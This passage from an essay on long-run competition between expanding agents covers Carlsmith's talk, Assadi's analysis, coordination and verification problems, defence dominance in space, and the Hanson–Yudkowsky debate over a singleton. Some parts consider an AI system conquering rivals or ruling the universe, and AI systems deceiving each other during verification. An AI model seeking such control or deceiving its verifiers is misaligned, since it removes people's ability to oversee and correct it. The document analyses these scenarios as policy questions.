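A world of pure expanders might still contain conscious beings. Expanders would probably need to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, which takes intelligence, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they would be conscious. Carlsmith regards this as an open question. He still thinks it plausible that unlimited competition would be very bad, and he considers that reason enough not to simply let it happen.

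A few of the technology enthusiasts who call themselves accelerationists come close to saying that whatever wins is good because it is strong, which is the moral reading of "might makes right". Carlsmith asks whether they would still say so if the winner were self-copying grey goo that ate their mothers.

### Agreements to contain expanders

Assadi discusses three things that could stop competition from determining the world's future: strong coordination among many parties, technology that strongly favours defence, and a world government. He finds it hard to see how people could choose their future without at least one of them. Someone who agrees can estimate the chance that all three will fail by multiplying their chances of failure. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, even when the others have failed, the result is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5 per cent.

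Assadi gives no estimate. If each chance of failure were 20 per cent, multiplying them would give a less than 1 per cent chance that all three fail. But such low figures would be hard to justify for all three, because a world with too much conflict to form a government would probably also be bad at keeping treaties.

Coordination doesn't always need an outside enforcer. Assadi borrows an example from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along one place every day, so over the year everybody got a turn at the best ones, and the fishers did the monitoring themselves.

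Agents with very different goals could make an agreement of this kind to contain locusts, and they would at first be stronger. Suppose a locust starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows by 3 per cent a period, while everyone else grows by 2 per cent. It would take about 471 periods to catch up with the rest combined. Until then the others could stop it, if they noticed the danger and did not all leave the work to each other. Superior power would decide that contest, but the agents who held it would have other goals, so the selection reading would be false.

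Such an agreement would be hard to check. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked harmless to expert judges but secretly let one side cheat. The winning entry changed the amount of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. A country could then have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

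Some people expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because those systems may be as hard to interpret as today's and technology may help deception more than openness.

### Whether defence is easier in space

Containing locusts matters less if everyone can easily defend what they have. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this being true in space at about 80 per cent. An attacker has to send a great deal across vast distances, while whoever got there first can defend a star system with a small part of its resources. If locusts ruin everything whenever defence is not easier, this estimate implies that leaving them completely alone would lose about a fifth of the future's value on average.

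Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about interstellar war, since nobody has experienced one. Carlsmith also admits that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack. Some weapons might also destroy everything without giving anyone more resources. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Guarding a star system against thieves would not protect it from vacuum decay.

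Defence dominance would make strategy stealing much more attractive, because the competition would end. As Assadi explains, a group could compete as hard as its rivals until it was safe, then turn to what it valued. The music lover could stop growing once nobody could take its resources, and give concerts from then on. But it would still have to claim those resources first. A civilisation that spent a thousand years thinking about its values before launching any ships might find that others had already taken the nearby stars.

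A defensive advantage can also disappear. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over most good land on the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The sea protected them less once ships improved. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to travel between them. That barrier will be more permanent, but societies that hope to rely on it will have to survive until then.

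### A single ruler

The other way out is for one authority to become strong enough to make rules for everybody. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a world order a *singleton*. It could be a world government or a very powerful AI system. Alexander wants one, and Carlsmith quotes his wish for "a Gardener over the entire universe" who would look after human values.

Hanson debated singletons online in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought a future without a singleton would be abhorrent. He expected that agents able to attack each other would devote huge resources to defence and deterrence, and would race to use up whatever nobody owned. A sadist with his own star system could torture enormous numbers of captive minds, and nobody could rescue them. Yudkowsky hoped for a benevolent AI that could prevent this. As a fallback, he suggested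 that human minds running on computers might live under a constitution, with a majority vote controlling the most basic powers.

Hanson worried that creating a singleton might take a war. If a group says its AI will take over the world, others may treat this as a declaration of total war, and a group that has overestimated its AI could cause a serious and needless conflict. Yudkowsky answered that writing a computer program doesn't hurt anybody. That is true, but rivals who believe the announcement have the same reason to strike first as a declining state facing a rising one.

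Another participant in the debate argued that a singleton could later dissolve itself, whereas nobody could call back a wave of colonists. This is a good reason to be careful about sending them, but a weaker reason to trust a singleton, since rulers with complete power do not often give it up.

Defenders of the argument for power can count a singleton as support if it conquers its rivals, because its values then last as a result of its having once been the strongest. Such a conquest would fit the outcome reading, but it would end the competition that the selection reading depends on. With no rivals left to keep up with, the singleton could devote as many resources as it likes to music. It also needn't have wanted power for its own sake, since strategy stealing lets agents with many different goals compete for the position.

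A singleton could also begin by consent. Assadi considers a process in which governments gradually hand powers to global bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons. It cannot use force against a country that ignores it, and Assadi says that global bodies that could would amount to a world government. The strength of the founding countries would affect the terms of such a union, as it affects other bargains, but it would not settle every detail.

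Even when only one power remains, its officials still compete for promotion and its factions for control, so people who love power may still gain it. Carlsmith says in his talk that selection happens at many levels at once, and that it is unclear whether anyone could stop all of it. The remaining power would also have to last, and Assadi observes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have lasted for only a tiny part of the time Earth has left to support life.

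An authority that could do all this would be frightening. Alexander admits that perfect coordination means "you risk Stalin", and Carlsmith thinks Alexander ends up accepting much of that risk. Carlsmith also observes that some people who worry about AI awkwardly resemble the systems they fear, because they object to an AI that wants to rule the universe but would like someone with their own values to rule it. In the talk, he compares suppressing possible rivals to what the Greek god Cronus did when he ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

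A bad world government might be very hard to get rid of. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that its leaders would have no better society to compare theirs with. They could also let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might make their rule more secure.

Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends on how bad open competition would be. Suppose the best future has a value of 100 and a tyranny has a value of 0. If open competition is worth 80, as the optimistic estimate about defence implies, a singleton is the better bet only if it has more than an 80 per cent chance of turning out well. If tyranny is worth −50 instead, the chance has to be above about 87 per cent. If open competition is worth only 20, a chance of about 47 per cent is enough, even with tyranny at −50.

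A less drastic option is to control agents that want only to expand while leaving most others alone. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control. Governments already ban people from making biological weapons in their basements, and can do so without telling them how to live. But an authority able to find and stop every expansionist agent in the galaxy could easily do much more.

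Even a ruler that did everything right might meet an alien civilisation that had never restrained its own competition. Carlsmith accepts that the ruler would lose or get drawn into a wasteful arms race. He guesses that life is so rare that no other civilisation is close enough to meet.
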